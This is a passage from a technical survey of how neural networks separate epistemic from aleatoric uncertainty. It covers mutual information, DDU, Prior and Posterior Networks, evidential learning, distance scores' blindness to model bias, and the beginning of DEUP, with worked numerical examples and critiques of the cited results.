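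One requirement is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner considers every class probability equally plausible. Mutual information violates this because, as shown earlier, it is higher when the learner's belief is split between the probabilities 0 and 1. A defender can reply that mutual information measures how much knowing the true probability would help the learner predict the label, and learning whether that probability is 0 or 1 would remove all doubt about the label.

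Another requirement, which mutual information does not meet, is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when a belief moves up or down without changing its spread. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 to a class, their mutual information is about 0.007 bits. If they assign 0 and 0.1 instead, the gap is the same but the mutual information is about 0.052 bits, seven times as much.

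Toure and Stephens (2026) defend this behaviour in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. The variance of a probability with mean $\mu$ can't exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$, so for a class with an average probability of 0.01 it is always below 0.01, however strongly the networks disagree. Mutual information partly corrects for this, because it is approximately $\tfrac12\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(p_k)/\mu_k$ over the classes $k$. Toure and Stephens use each term as a separate score for its class. In grading diabetic eye disease, they used the scores for the dangerous grades to choose which cases to refer to a doctor. This lowered their measure of missed serious cases by 34.7% compared with mutual information.

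They also state that mutual information can violate a third requirement, that spreading a belief out around the same mean should not lower epistemic uncertainty. This claim appears to be mistaken. Entropy is concave, so such a change cannot raise the expected entropy and therefore cannot lower the mutual information.

Wimmer and colleagues' more practical concern is that the aleatoric estimate is least reliable when epistemic uncertainty is high. If a learner treats all probabilities of a binary outcome as equally plausible, its expected entropy is 0.72 bits, but the true entropy could be anything from 0 to 1. Ensemble size also limits the mutual information, which can't exceed $\log_2 M$ bits for $M$ networks. With four networks the limit is 2 bits, while the entropy over ImageNet's 1,000 classes can reach almost 10.

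What to vary may still matter more than which measure to use. Toure and Stephens found that the quality of the approximate posterior affected their results at least as much as the measure applied to it.

### Does the spread grow with distance?

Near a training example, training pushes all the networks towards the same label. Farther away, differences between the untrained networks can survive. The formula for very wide networks shows when this produces a distance-like score. Suppose the kernel is the squared-exponential one used earlier for Gaussian processes, with length scale 1, and the untrained outputs have the same covariance. With one training input at 0 and no regularisation, the variance over seeds is

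$$\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\hat f(x)\big) = 1-e^{-x^2}.$$

This is 0 at the training input, 0.22 at $x=0.5$ and 0.98 at $x=2$, almost the same as the Gaussian process variance in the earlier example. The result depends on the kernel decaying with distance, which the kernels of real networks don't necessarily do.

A simple exception is a ReLU network with no constant terms in any layer. ReLU units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying this network's input by 100 multiplies its output by 100. If every member of an ensemble of such networks predicts 2 at some training input $x_1$, every member predicts 200 at $100x_1$, and the spread there is zero. An ordinary Mahalanobis score would usually flag this input, because its feature vector is also 100 times as long. Scores that first scale the feature vectors to length 1 would miss it.

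In classification, the spread can shrink even when the networks' raw outputs move apart. For example, suppose two classifiers give the positive class the probabilities $1/(1+e^{-1.5x})$ and $1/(1+e^{-2.5x})$. Between $x=1$ and $x=5$, the gap between their raw outputs grows from 1 to 5. But the probabilities rise from 0.82 and 0.92 to above 0.999, so the mutual information falls almost to zero.

Fellaji and Pennerath found failures of this kind with real images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images had *lower* epistemic estimates on average than the familiar ones for large networks trained on few images and for small networks trained on many. In those cases the AUROC fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Detection worked well for large networks trained on many images. When they trained networks on handwritten digits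 and tested them on pictures of clothing, the unfamiliar images always had the higher average, but for ensembles the gap narrowed as the networks grew. The training loss does not reward disagreement away from the data, so whether the networks disagree there depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the amount of training.

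## Can one network report unfamiliar inputs separately from noisy labels?

When a classifier gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, the input may be ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. An ensemble can distinguish these cases if its members disagree about unfamiliar inputs, but it needs several networks. Some methods try to make the same distinction with a single network, usually by combining its class probabilities with a distance score.

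### Density for familiarity, entropy for noise

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, proposed the simplest of these methods, known as DDU. They train an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, which discourage feature collapse. They then pass the training set through the network once more and fit a separate Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class. For a new input with feature vector $z$, the density is

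$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of that class. A low density stands for high epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the network's own class probabilities, called softmax entropy after the function that produces them, stands for aleatoric uncertainty.

DDU uses the entropy only if the density is high, so the four possible combinations lead to three outcomes.

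| Feature density | Softmax entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Familiar input with a clear label |
| High | High | Familiar input with an ambiguous label |
| Low | Low | Unfamiliar input, entropy ignored |
| Low | High | Unfamiliar input, entropy ignored |

The cut-off comes from the training densities. Mukhoti and colleagues give it as a 99% quantile, presumably the value that 99% of training examples exceed. (Their pseudo-code has the comparison the wrong way round, and as printed it would reject the familiar inputs.)

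The fitted Gaussians can also provide class probabilities without the softmax output, but the Gaussians that best describe the features do not generally give the best class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, they classified almost as accurately as the softmax output (95.9% against 96.0%), but their average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the softmax output.

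### A test with ambiguous digits

Standard image benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so a method can detect unfamiliar images well on them even if it can't distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built a dataset with both kinds of image. They used a generative model to blend pairs of handwritten digits into images that could be read as either digit, and gave each image several labels drawn from the class probabilities of an existing ensemble. They mixed 60,000 of these images with 60,000 ordinary digits for training and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images.

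The table shows how well each score separated digits of both kinds from clothing, as AUROC.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early image classifier | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16, a deeper one without residual connections | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation (DDU) | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Entropy gave similar results in all three networks because many ambiguous digits had the same entropy as clothing. Density identified clothing almost perfectly in the third network, where it was low for clothing but not for ambiguous digits.

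The way the test was built makes the separation easier, though. Mukhoti and colleagues removed "junk" blends by discarding images for which an ensemble's mutual information was high. The ambiguous digits that remain are therefore familiar to the ensemble, and the test has few images that are both ambiguous and unfamiliar. Clothing is also very different from digits.

One experiment tested whether this separation is useful in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which examples an expert should label next. The pool contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When the model chose inputs with high softmax entropy, most of the labels went to ambiguous digits, which taught it little, and its accuracy peaked at about 50%. Choosing inputs with low feature density instead gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels. An ensemble of three networks also did well when it chose by mutual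 information, but it took three times as much computation to train.

DDU detected unfamiliar images well in one test but did little better than guessing in a harder one. It distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 97.9% (guessing would give 50%), compared with 97.7% for an ensemble of five networks. The harder test was to distinguish ImageNet images from photographs chosen to be difficult for ImageNet classifiers. There, DDU scored 59.4% with a standard residual network, compared with 55.5% for an ensemble of three.

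### Why entropy needs a familiar input

Training constrains a network's class probabilities only where there are examples. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrated this by training five networks on data with one input variable. The classes overlapped around −4 and 4, and there was no data between −2 and 2. All five networks had high entropy in the overlaps. In the gap they disagreed, and the entropy of any one network could be anywhere from low to high.

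They also proved that this inconsistency must occur whenever an ensemble's mutual information differs between two inputs with the same total entropy. In the earlier example, two networks had a total entropy of one bit both when they each gave a class probability 0.5 and when one gave it 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the first case is an ambiguous input and the second an unfamiliar one, each network has lower entropy at the unfamiliar input. Someone who had trained only one of them would conclude that its prediction was more certain for the unfamiliar input.

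The same reasoning applies to any ensemble. If two inputs have the same total uncertainty, the one with more mutual information must have lower expected entropy, so at least some members have lower entropy on that input.

Mukhoti and colleagues add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only within the training distribution, because the conditional probability $p(y\mid x)=p(x,y)/p(x)$ is undefined where $p(x)=0$. In practice, labels for a new kind of input can still be noisy. For example, taxi trips from a district missing from the records would still vary in length with the traffic. But the network has no labels from which to estimate that noise, so when DDU assigns an input a low density, the amount of label noise remains unknown.

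### A distribution over class probabilities

DDU reports two separate numbers. Malinin and Gales had earlier built the distinction into the prediction itself. In an ordinary Bayesian network, once the weights $\theta$ are fixed, so are the class probabilities. A *Prior Network* adds another layer, outputting a distribution over the vector of class probabilities $\mu$ even for fixed weights:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\iint \underbrace{p(y\mid\mu)}_{\text{label noise}}\;\underbrace{p(\mu\mid x,\theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\;\underbrace{p(\theta\mid D)}_{\text{parameters}}\;d\mu\,d\theta .$$

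Malinin and Gales wanted to separate the three kinds of uncertainty because they call for different actions. Distributional uncertainty, for example, would be a reason to collect data from the new distribution. In their implementation, however, they replace the last factor with a single set of trained weights, so the output can't show how the prediction would vary with another seed or training set. Their follow-up paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), splits total uncertainty into only two parts and treats "epistemic" and "distributional" as two names for the same part.

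The middle factor is usually a *Dirichlet distribution*, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class. Its mean prediction for class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$ is the concentration. A higher concentration means less spread around the mean. With two classes and equal whole-number parameters $(a,a)$, the expected entropy in nats is

$$\frac{1}{a+1}+\frac{1}{a+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{2a}.$$

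The expected entropy is $\tfrac12$ for $(1,1)$ and about 0.691 for $(100,100)$. The mean prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so the total entropy is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$. Subtracting the expected entropy gives a mutual information of 0.193 for $(1,1)$ and 0.0025 for $(100,100)$.

| Parameters | Mean for first class | Total entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
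| (199, 1) | 0.995 | 0.031 | 0.002 | −4.3 | Clear label |
| (100, 100) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.0025 | −1.9 | Ambiguous label |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0 | Unfamiliar input |

Differential entropy measures how spread out the Dirichlet itself is. It can be negative, and with two classes it reaches its maximum of 0 when all values of $\mu$ are equally likely.

Ordinary training can't teach a network the concentration, because the usual loss depends only on the Dirichlet's mean. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_c$ for each class and turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax. If we set $\alpha_c=e^{z_c}$, the Dirichlet's mean is the softmax output. Adding the same constant to all the logits multiplies every $\alpha_c$ by the same factor. This changes the concentration but not the mean, so the loss stays the same.

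Malinin and Gales therefore give the network explicit targets. For in-distribution training examples, the target is a concentrated Dirichlet centred near the correct class. For OOD examples, it is the flat Dirichlet, with every parameter equal to 1. This requires OOD examples during training, either generated or taken from another dataset.

In one experiment, networks were trained and tested on digits with strong random noise added to the pixels, with characters from other alphabets as the unfamiliar images. Without noise, all the scores tested worked almost perfectly. With noise, the AUROC of an ordinary network's entropy fell to 58.4%. The Prior Network's mutual information fell to 22.3%, far worse than guessing, but its differential entropy still scored 99.8%.

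A possible reason is that an input often labelled as either of two classes has two conflicting targets, one near each class. The original loss favours a Dirichlet that covers both targets, with most of its probability near 0 and 1. For example, a Dirichlet with parameters $(0.1, 0.1)$ has a mutual information of 0.56 nats, compared with 0.193 for the flat Dirichlet. But its differential entropy is about −6.3, so the flat Dirichlet is still more uncertain by that measure. The follow-up paper reversed the direction of the divergence in the loss to avoid targets with several peaks.

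The dependence on OOD training examples is harder to fix. In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) trained the reversed version on digits and measured how well it detected unfamiliar images, using the area under the precision-recall curve. With random noise images as the OOD training examples, it scored 72% on clothing and 54% on Japanese characters. With clothing as the OOD training examples, it scored 100% on clothing but only 78% on Japanese characters. It therefore learned much more about the kind of unfamiliar image it had trained on than about unfamiliar images in general.

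### Turning density into counts

Charpentier and colleagues removed the need for OOD examples by using feature density to set the concentration. They start from Bayes' rule for a single set of class probabilities. With a flat prior, observing 99 examples of each of two classes changes the parameters from $(1,1)$ to $(100,100)$, so each parameter is the number of examples seen from its class, plus one.

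A *Posterior Network* estimates such a count for every input. An encoder maps the input to a short feature vector $z$, and a density model $p(z\mid c)$ describes the features of each class. If the training set has $N_c$ examples of class $c$, the parameters are

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, p(z\mid c).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 examples of each of two classes. If both densities are 0.099 at some point, the parameters are $(100,100)$, which indicates an ambiguous label. If both are 0.000001, the parameters are about $(1.001,1.001)$, which indicates an unfamiliar input. Each density must integrate to one, so the network can't assign high counts everywhere, whereas a Prior Network could.

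The density model is a normalising flow, an invertible function that turns a simple distribution into a more complicated one whose density is still easy to calculate. Charpentier and colleagues train it together with the encoder.

One test of the Posterior Network used measurements from electric drives, with two of the 11 classes left out of training to serve as the unfamiliar inputs. The network's concentration reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 88.7%, compared with 50.6% for an ensemble and 38.1% for the reversed Prior Network. Another test used photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255 on networks trained on values from 0 to 1. With a VGG-16 encoder, the Posterior Network scored 99.3%, compared with 53.7% for Monte Carlo dropout, although such inputs are extremely far from the training data.

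*Evidential deep learning* also outputs a Dirichlet distribution, but without a density model. The network predicts a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each class and sets $\alpha_c=1+e_c$, and training penalizes evidence for wrong classes. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2024) found on a two-dimensional example that the method was uncertain mainly along the boundary between classes and remained confident far from the data.

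Their method, DAEDL, adds the density after training. They fit one Gaussian per class to the features, as in DDU, and rescale the log density of each new input using the lowest and highest values in the training set:

$$s(x)=\frac{\log q(z)-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}},\qquad \alpha_c=\exp\big(s(x)\,z_c(x)\big).$$

Here $z_c(x)$ is the network's logit for class $c$, and $s$ is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The effect for logits of 4 and 0 is as follows.

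| $s$ | Parameters | Probability of first class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (54.6, 1) | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | (7.4, 1) | 0.88 |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0.5 |

For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, DAEDL's concentration scored 85.5%, compared with 79.1% for ordinary evidential learning and 77.7% for a Posterior Network. DAEDL also had a higher classification accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 83.6% for evidential learning and 84.9% for the Posterior Network.

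However, these results give little evidence about whether DAEDL separates noise from unfamiliarity. Its highest class probability, which Yoon and Kim use as the aleatoric score, and its concentration both scored 85.5% at detecting house numbers. This is expected, because lowering $s$ makes the class probabilities more equal and also changes the concentration. The formula can also give a familiar but ambiguous input the same output as an unfamiliar one. When $s=1$, logits of $(0,0)$ still give parameters of $(1,1)$, while logits of $(4,4)$ give $(54.6,54.6)$ and the same class probabilities. Whether the network separates these cases therefore depends on the overall level of its logits, which comes from training.

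### What the training loss determines

Training data contain labels, but not the true probabilities or how uncertain one should be about them. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) question whether a network can learn a second-order distribution from such data by minimising a loss. They note that most methods have settings that directly control the amount of uncertainty, which makes the epistemic estimate largely arbitrary.

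Jürgens and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the learned second-order distribution with a reference distribution. They studied two losses for scoring it. The *inner loss* averages the distribution into one prediction and scores that, while the *outer loss* scores every possible prediction separately and averages the losses. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) summarises their theorems as showing that the inner loss has no unique minimiser and that, without a regulariser, the outer loss is minimised by a distribution with no spread.

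To see why, suppose that both labels are equally likely at some input and the loss is logarithmic. The inner loss is $\ln 2$ for both $(1,1)$ and $(100,100)$, because both predict 0.5, so minimizing it favors neither. The outer loss is 1 for $(1,1)$ and 0.696 for $(100,100)$. It keeps falling towards 0.693 as the concentration grows, so training would push the concentration to infinity.

The usual remedy is to reward spread by subtracting $\lambda$ times the Dirichlet's differential entropy from the loss. If the network can choose its output freely at this input, the best parameters are then exactly

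$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{2\lambda},\;1+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big).$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ this gives $(6,6)$ and a mutual information of 0.040 nats. With $\lambda=0.01$ it gives $(51,51)$ and 0.005 nats. Bayes' rule with a flat prior would give $(1+\tfrac n2,1+\tfrac n2)$ after $n$ evenly split labels. So $\lambda$ plays the role of $1/n$, and the result doesn't depend on the actual number of labels. A value of $\lambda$ that gives the correct uncertainty at inputs with 100 labels would be wrong at inputs with ten or 10,000.

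The third theorem in that summary is weaker. It states that for any data distribution, some value of $\lambda$ makes the outer-loss solution differ from the reference distribution. That does not rule out a better value for a particular task. A real network's outputs also can't take arbitrary values at every input, because nearby inputs share the same weights. Jiménez and colleagues take these critiques to mean that evidential estimates are useful only as relative measures, which is still enough for OOD detection.

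The critique's theorems don't apply to DDU, a density-based method, because no loss rewards or penalises the spread of its Gaussians. DDU computes them after training, from the means and covariances of the features. But DDU avoids the problem partly because it estimates less, giving a density that ranks inputs and no second-order distribution whose spread could be right or wrong.

A Posterior Network is more exposed to the critique because Charpentier and colleagues train the encoder and the density together, with an outer loss and an entropy term. The encoder can raise the density by packing the features closer together. Halving the width of every cluster in a six-dimensional feature space raises the density inside the clusters, and therefore the estimated counts, by a factor of $2^6=64$, although there are no new data. Requiring each density to integrate to one does not prevent this, but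 it does ensure that the density outside the clusters falls. The critique therefore affects the size of the counts more than the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Charpentier and colleagues set the weight of the entropy term to 0.00001 and report that the results were fairly insensitive to it.

They also tried fitting the density after training the encoder, which removes this influence. This lowered the detection score on the drive measurements from 88.7% to 71.8%. Joint training may help because it shapes the features to suit the density model. DDU shows that a separately fitted density can work well with constrained features, but the two papers used different networks and data.

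DAEDL lies between these cases. It fits the density separately, but uses it only to multiply the logits of a network already trained with a regularised loss. For an input with $s=1$, the density does not change the logits, so the concentration depends only on the trained network.

### Rare or shifted?

Even a perfect estimate of the training density would not show whether an input comes from a new distribution or from a rarely sampled part of the old one. Suppose that one in ten inputs during use comes from a new source. The probability that an input with features $z$ is one of them is

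$$\frac{0.1\,p_{\text{new}}(z)}{0.1\,p_{\text{new}}(z)+0.9\,p_{\text{train}}(z)}.$$

If both densities are 0.001, this probability is 10%. If the new source's density is 0.00001, the probability falls to about 0.1%. The training density is the same in both cases, and no method can determine the new source's density from training data alone.

The Gaussians in DDU can make the confusion worse. In a class of 50,000 examples with one feature, that feature might be centred on 0 for 99% of the examples and on 10 for the other 1%, with variance 1 in both groups. A single Gaussian fitted to the class has mean 0.1 and variance 1.99, so points at 10 and −9.8 both have a Mahalanobis score of about 49. But there are 500 training examples around 10 and none around −9.8. A cut-off that rejects the least dense 1% of the training set would reject almost exactly the subgroup around 10, even if the network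 classifies it perfectly. Distance to the 50th-nearest neighbour would easily distinguish the two points.

A sufficiently flexible density model would also place a small peak at 10, with a height of about 0.004. A Posterior Network multiplies this height by the class size, which gives about 200 observations. If the class had only 500 examples, the density would be the same but the count would be about 2. The count can therefore distinguish a rare but well-sampled region from one with hardly any data. This works only if the flow can represent the small peak, but Charpentier and colleagues mostly used a simple type of flow with about 80 parameters per class. Even an accurate count of 2 doesn't show whether the input is a rare case or a shifted one.

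The density in DDU has no such factor for the size of the training set. If we double the data without changing their distribution, the true density stays the same, even though epistemic uncertainty falls everywhere. However, Mukhoti and colleagues found that the average log density on test digits rose from about $-2.7\times10^{14}$ with 1% of the training set to about −1,300 with 10%. The first value is probably so extreme because 1% is about 120 images per class, too few to estimate a covariance matrix for hundreds of features.

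In DAEDL, the confusion follows from the formula. The least dense training example has $s=0$, so all its parameters equal 1, as they would for an input infinitely far away. The scale of $s$ also depends on this one example. If training log densities run from −1,500 to −500, a new input at −1,000 has $s=0.5$. If the training set also contained a stray example at −5,500 and the fitted Gaussians stayed the same, the new input would have $s=0.9$. For a class with a logit of 4, the parameter would rise from 7.4 to 36.6.

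Prior Networks are the exception, because they are also trained on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. A rare training example has a concentrated target, while an OOD example has a flat one, so the network can learn to distinguish them even if both lie in sparse regions. This helps only if the shift during use resembles the OOD examples used in training.

For a single input, the practical response may be the same either way, such as asking an expert. The difference matters more for monitoring, which can use many inputs at once. If a cut-off rejects 1% of familiar inputs, we expect about 10 rejections in 1,000 independent familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of about 3. Sixty rejections would be strong evidence that the input distribution had changed, even though any one of those inputs could have been a rare case.

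## Can distance reveal a model's systematic bias?

Ensembles miss model bias because networks that share an error also agree with one another. Distance scores don't rely on disagreement, but Jiménez and colleagues think they also fail to account for this bias. In their view, distance methods capture a form of distributional uncertainty, because predictions tend to be unreliable far from the training data, but don't split epistemic uncertainty into data and procedural parts. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, since the only distance-like method in their simulation was a Gaussian process.

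The earlier examples with one training input confirm the claim about data and procedural uncertainty. In them, the Gaussian process variance was almost the same as the variance over seeds of a very wide network, so a user who had only the number could not tell which of the two it measured. Plain distance also ignores label noise, although quadrupling the noise variance quadruples the variance of an average of nearby labels across datasets.

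### Two tasks with the same inputs

The simplest case is a distance score computed from features that don't depend on the labels, such as the raw inputs or the features of a network trained earlier on other data. The score at a new input then depends only on that input and the training inputs. If two tasks have the same training inputs but different true functions, every input gets the same score in both tasks, even though the model's bias can differ between them.

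Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the model is a straight line fitted to unlimited data. If the true mean is $x$, the line matches it exactly. If the true mean is $x^2$, the best line is flat at a height of one third.

| Input | Training density | Squared bias if the truth is $x$ | Squared bias if the truth is $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.58 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.00 |
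| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 |

The density is the same in every row, so it can't show which task has the bias or where the bias is largest. The distance to the $k$-th neighbour has the further problem that it shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, while the bias of the straight line stays the same. The inputs therefore look more familiar without the predictions getting any better.

A test on real images fits this argument. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis score best separated artificially corrupted photographs from clean ones, probably because they had tuned it on the same corruptions. But it could not identify the clean photographs that the network had misclassified. Those mistakes come from noise as well as bias, so the test doesn't isolate bias. Still, a score that reflected bias on familiar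 images should have had some success.

### Can the labels reach the score through the features?

Most distance scores use features from the same network that makes the predictions. Training shapes those features to fit the labels, so a different true function would usually produce different features and distances. The argument from two tasks therefore doesn't rule out that such a score contains some information about bias.

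The score still can't determine the bias, because part of the bias can arise after the features are computed. Suppose a network has a single feature $h$, whose square averages 1 over the data, and the true mean is $2h$. The output layer multiplies $h$ by a weight $w$, and training adds a penalty $\lambda w^2$ to the average squared error. The best weight is then $w=2/(1+\lambda)$. Without a penalty, the weight is 2 and there is no bias. With $\lambda=1$, the weight is 1, so the squared bias at $h=1$ is also 1. If we freeze the features and change only this penalty, the bias changes but every distance stays the same.

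Bias can even make an input look *more* familiar. In the example of feature collapse, the network left out the variable $x_2$ because the labels didn't depend on it. If the labels depended on it slightly, regularisation could still lead the network to leave it out. That omission would make the predictions wrong for inputs with an extreme $x_2$, and would also make a distance score in feature space treat those inputs as ordinary.

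Perhaps some training procedure could make distances grow with bias. A high score could then come from either a rare input that the network predicts correctly or a common one that it predicts badly. Telling these apart would require comparing predictions with labels near the input, so the labels would reveal the bias rather than the distance.

### Bias that looks like noise

Labels do enter another part of many regression networks. Besides the predicted mean $\hat f(x)$, such a network has a second output, the variance head, which estimates the noise variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$. Training minimises

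$$\frac{(y-\hat f(x))^2}{2\hat\sigma^2(x)}+\frac12\log\hat\sigma^2(x).$$

For a fixed mean prediction, the average of this loss over new labels is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2(x)$ equals the expected squared error. With a true mean $f(x)$ and true noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$, that is

$$\hat\sigma^2(x)=\sigma^2(x)+\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2 .$$

The network's noise estimate therefore includes its own squared error. Jiménez and colleagues give this formula in their appendix, but their main text adds $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error, which counts the noise twice. For a true mean of 1.0, a prediction of 0.7 and a noise variance of 0.04, the appendix formula gives 0.13, which the derivation supports, and the main-text formula gives 0.17.

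In the earlier example, the two networks trained on dataset A predicted 0.6 and 0.8. If their variance heads followed the formula, their noise estimates would be 0.20 and 0.08, or 0.14 on average. The spread between the networks adds an epistemic estimate of 0.01, for a total of 0.15. This total is about right, since the networks' average squared error is 0.14. But the ensemble's noise estimate is 0.14 when the true noise is only 0.04, so a team relying on this split would conclude that it had almost nothing left to learn at that input.

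The formula assumes that errors on the training labels resemble errors on new ones. A network that has memorised its training labels has training errors close to zero, so its noise estimate is too low. Where there are no training labels, the variance head has to extrapolate. The noise estimate therefore includes bias mainly where the network has data but underfits them. Jiménez and colleagues discuss several modified training schemes, including one that trains the mean first. These may improve the mean prediction, but any remaining error still enters the noise estimate.

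In the synthetic task, the noise estimates were much further from the truth in the half of the inputs with more bias. The taxi data are less clear. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips estimated an average noise variance of 0.1222, compared with a reference value of 0.1218 from five networks trained on all the trips. The ensemble's estimate was therefore barely inflated on average, though the gap was larger where the model was less accurate. The reference value also comes from variance heads, so any bias that the five networks share with the ensemble affects both estimates and cancels out when they are compared.

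### How large was the bias?

In the synthetic task the true function is known, so Jiménez and colleagues could measure the bias directly. The bias columns below come from their results. The last two columns compare the squared bias with each method's epistemic variance.

| Method | Bias, 100 points | Bias, 500 points | Square of bias, 500 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
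| Reference distribution | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.147 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.125 | 0.085 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.190 | 0.119 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.127 | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.013 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.179 | 0.129 | 0.017 | 0.378 |
| Evidential regression | 0.269 | 0.168 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
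| Gaussian process | 0.194 | 0.172 | 0.030 | 0.008 |

Jiménez and colleagues write that the bias is often larger than the epistemic estimate. However, their bias column appears to be an unsquared average difference, while the epistemic estimate is a variance, so the two are comparable only after squaring the bias. Their conclusion still mostly holds. With 500 points, the squared bias is clearly larger than the variance for five of the eight methods and about equal to it for variational inference. The true gap is probably bigger, because the average of squared biases is at least as large as the square of the average bias, and much larger when the bias is concentrated in one region, as it is here.

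The Gaussian process is the method in the table closest to a distance score. Its variance averaged 0.008 with both 100 and 500 points, while its bias fell only from 0.194 to 0.172. The squared bias, which is a lower bound, was still around four times the variance at both sizes. This isn't a clean test of distance, because the labels probably influenced the variance through the length scale or the noise setting. If those settings had been fixed, more data would have lowered the variance.

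I put less weight on the noise estimates in the same results. The true noise has a standard deviation of $x^2$, which averages about 0.58 over inputs drawn like the training data. With 500 points, the reference networks' average estimate was 1.04, yet the reported average gap from the truth was 0.076. The last two figures can't both be right unless the test inputs came from a different distribution than the training data.

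### Hard regions that are also sparse

A distance score could easily have seemed to detect bias in this task. The training inputs come from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, whose density is

$$p(x)=\frac{x^{0.2}(1-x)^{-0.5}}{1.79}.$$

That gives a density of 0.37 at $x=0.1$ and 1.73 at $x=0.9$, about a fifth as much on the left as on the right. The true curve is also hardest to fit on the left, where it completes about six cycles between 0 and 0.1. On average, only 3 of 100 training points, or 15 of 500, fall in that interval.

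With one input variable, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour is roughly proportional to one over the density, so it would be almost five times as large at 0.1 as at 0.9. Across the whole range, this distance would rise and fall with the bias, even though it is calculated without labels. This would happen only because the designers had put the hard part of the curve where the data were sparse, but a researcher who plotted distance against bias might conclude that distance measures bias.

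To separate the two, one could divide the range into four stretches:

| | Slowly varying curve | Rapidly varying curve |
|---|---|---|
| Many training points | Easy and familiar | Hard and familiar |
| Few training points | Easy and unfamiliar | Hard and unfamiliar |

The noise and the height of the curve should be the same in all four stretches, and their order should change between repetitions. Retraining on many datasets with many seeds would then give the bias in each stretch. A distance between raw inputs should be about the same for the easy and hard stretches in each row, whatever the bias. But if distances between learned features differ within a row, the features contain some information about difficulty beyond how common the inputs are.

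A quicker check would keep the original curve and replace each training input $x$ with $1-x$. About 35 of 100 training points would then fall below 0.1, up from 3, and the largest distances would move to the right, where the curve is simple. This check could expose a false correlation. It couldn't hold the bias fixed, because the extra data on the left should also lower the bias there.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, used a similar control in an out-of-distribution detection test. They trained models on white wines and tested which methods could detect red ones. Mahalanobis distance alone had an AUROC of 0.98, but this fell to 0.54, close to chance, when they compared only red and white wines at matched distances from the training data. The matched red wines still had unusual combinations of features,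 and a Gaussian process used as a reference was more uncertain about them. The test concerned uncertainty in general, not bias specifically, but it shows that uncertainty can still differ between inputs when distance is held constant.

### Learning the error from held-out labels

For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend that developers assess bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, and use several complementary methods. Treating the estimates as lower bounds is sensible for ensembles but not in general, because in the simulation the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave estimates far above the variance and squared bias combined.

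Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, turned the use of held-out data into a method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. They define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk:

$$\mathrm{ER}(\hat f,x)=\underbrace{R(\hat f,x)}_{\text{expected loss}}-\underbrace{A(x)}_{\text{lowest possible loss}} .$$

For squared error, this is the squared distance between prediction and truth. For logarithmic loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities.

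The basic version of DEUP works as follows:

1. Train the main network on the training set.
2. Apply it to labelled examples held out from training and record its loss on each one.
3. Train a second model, the error predictor $e(x)$, to predict that loss from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate of the noise, $a(x)$, to get $u(x)=e(x)-a(x)$.

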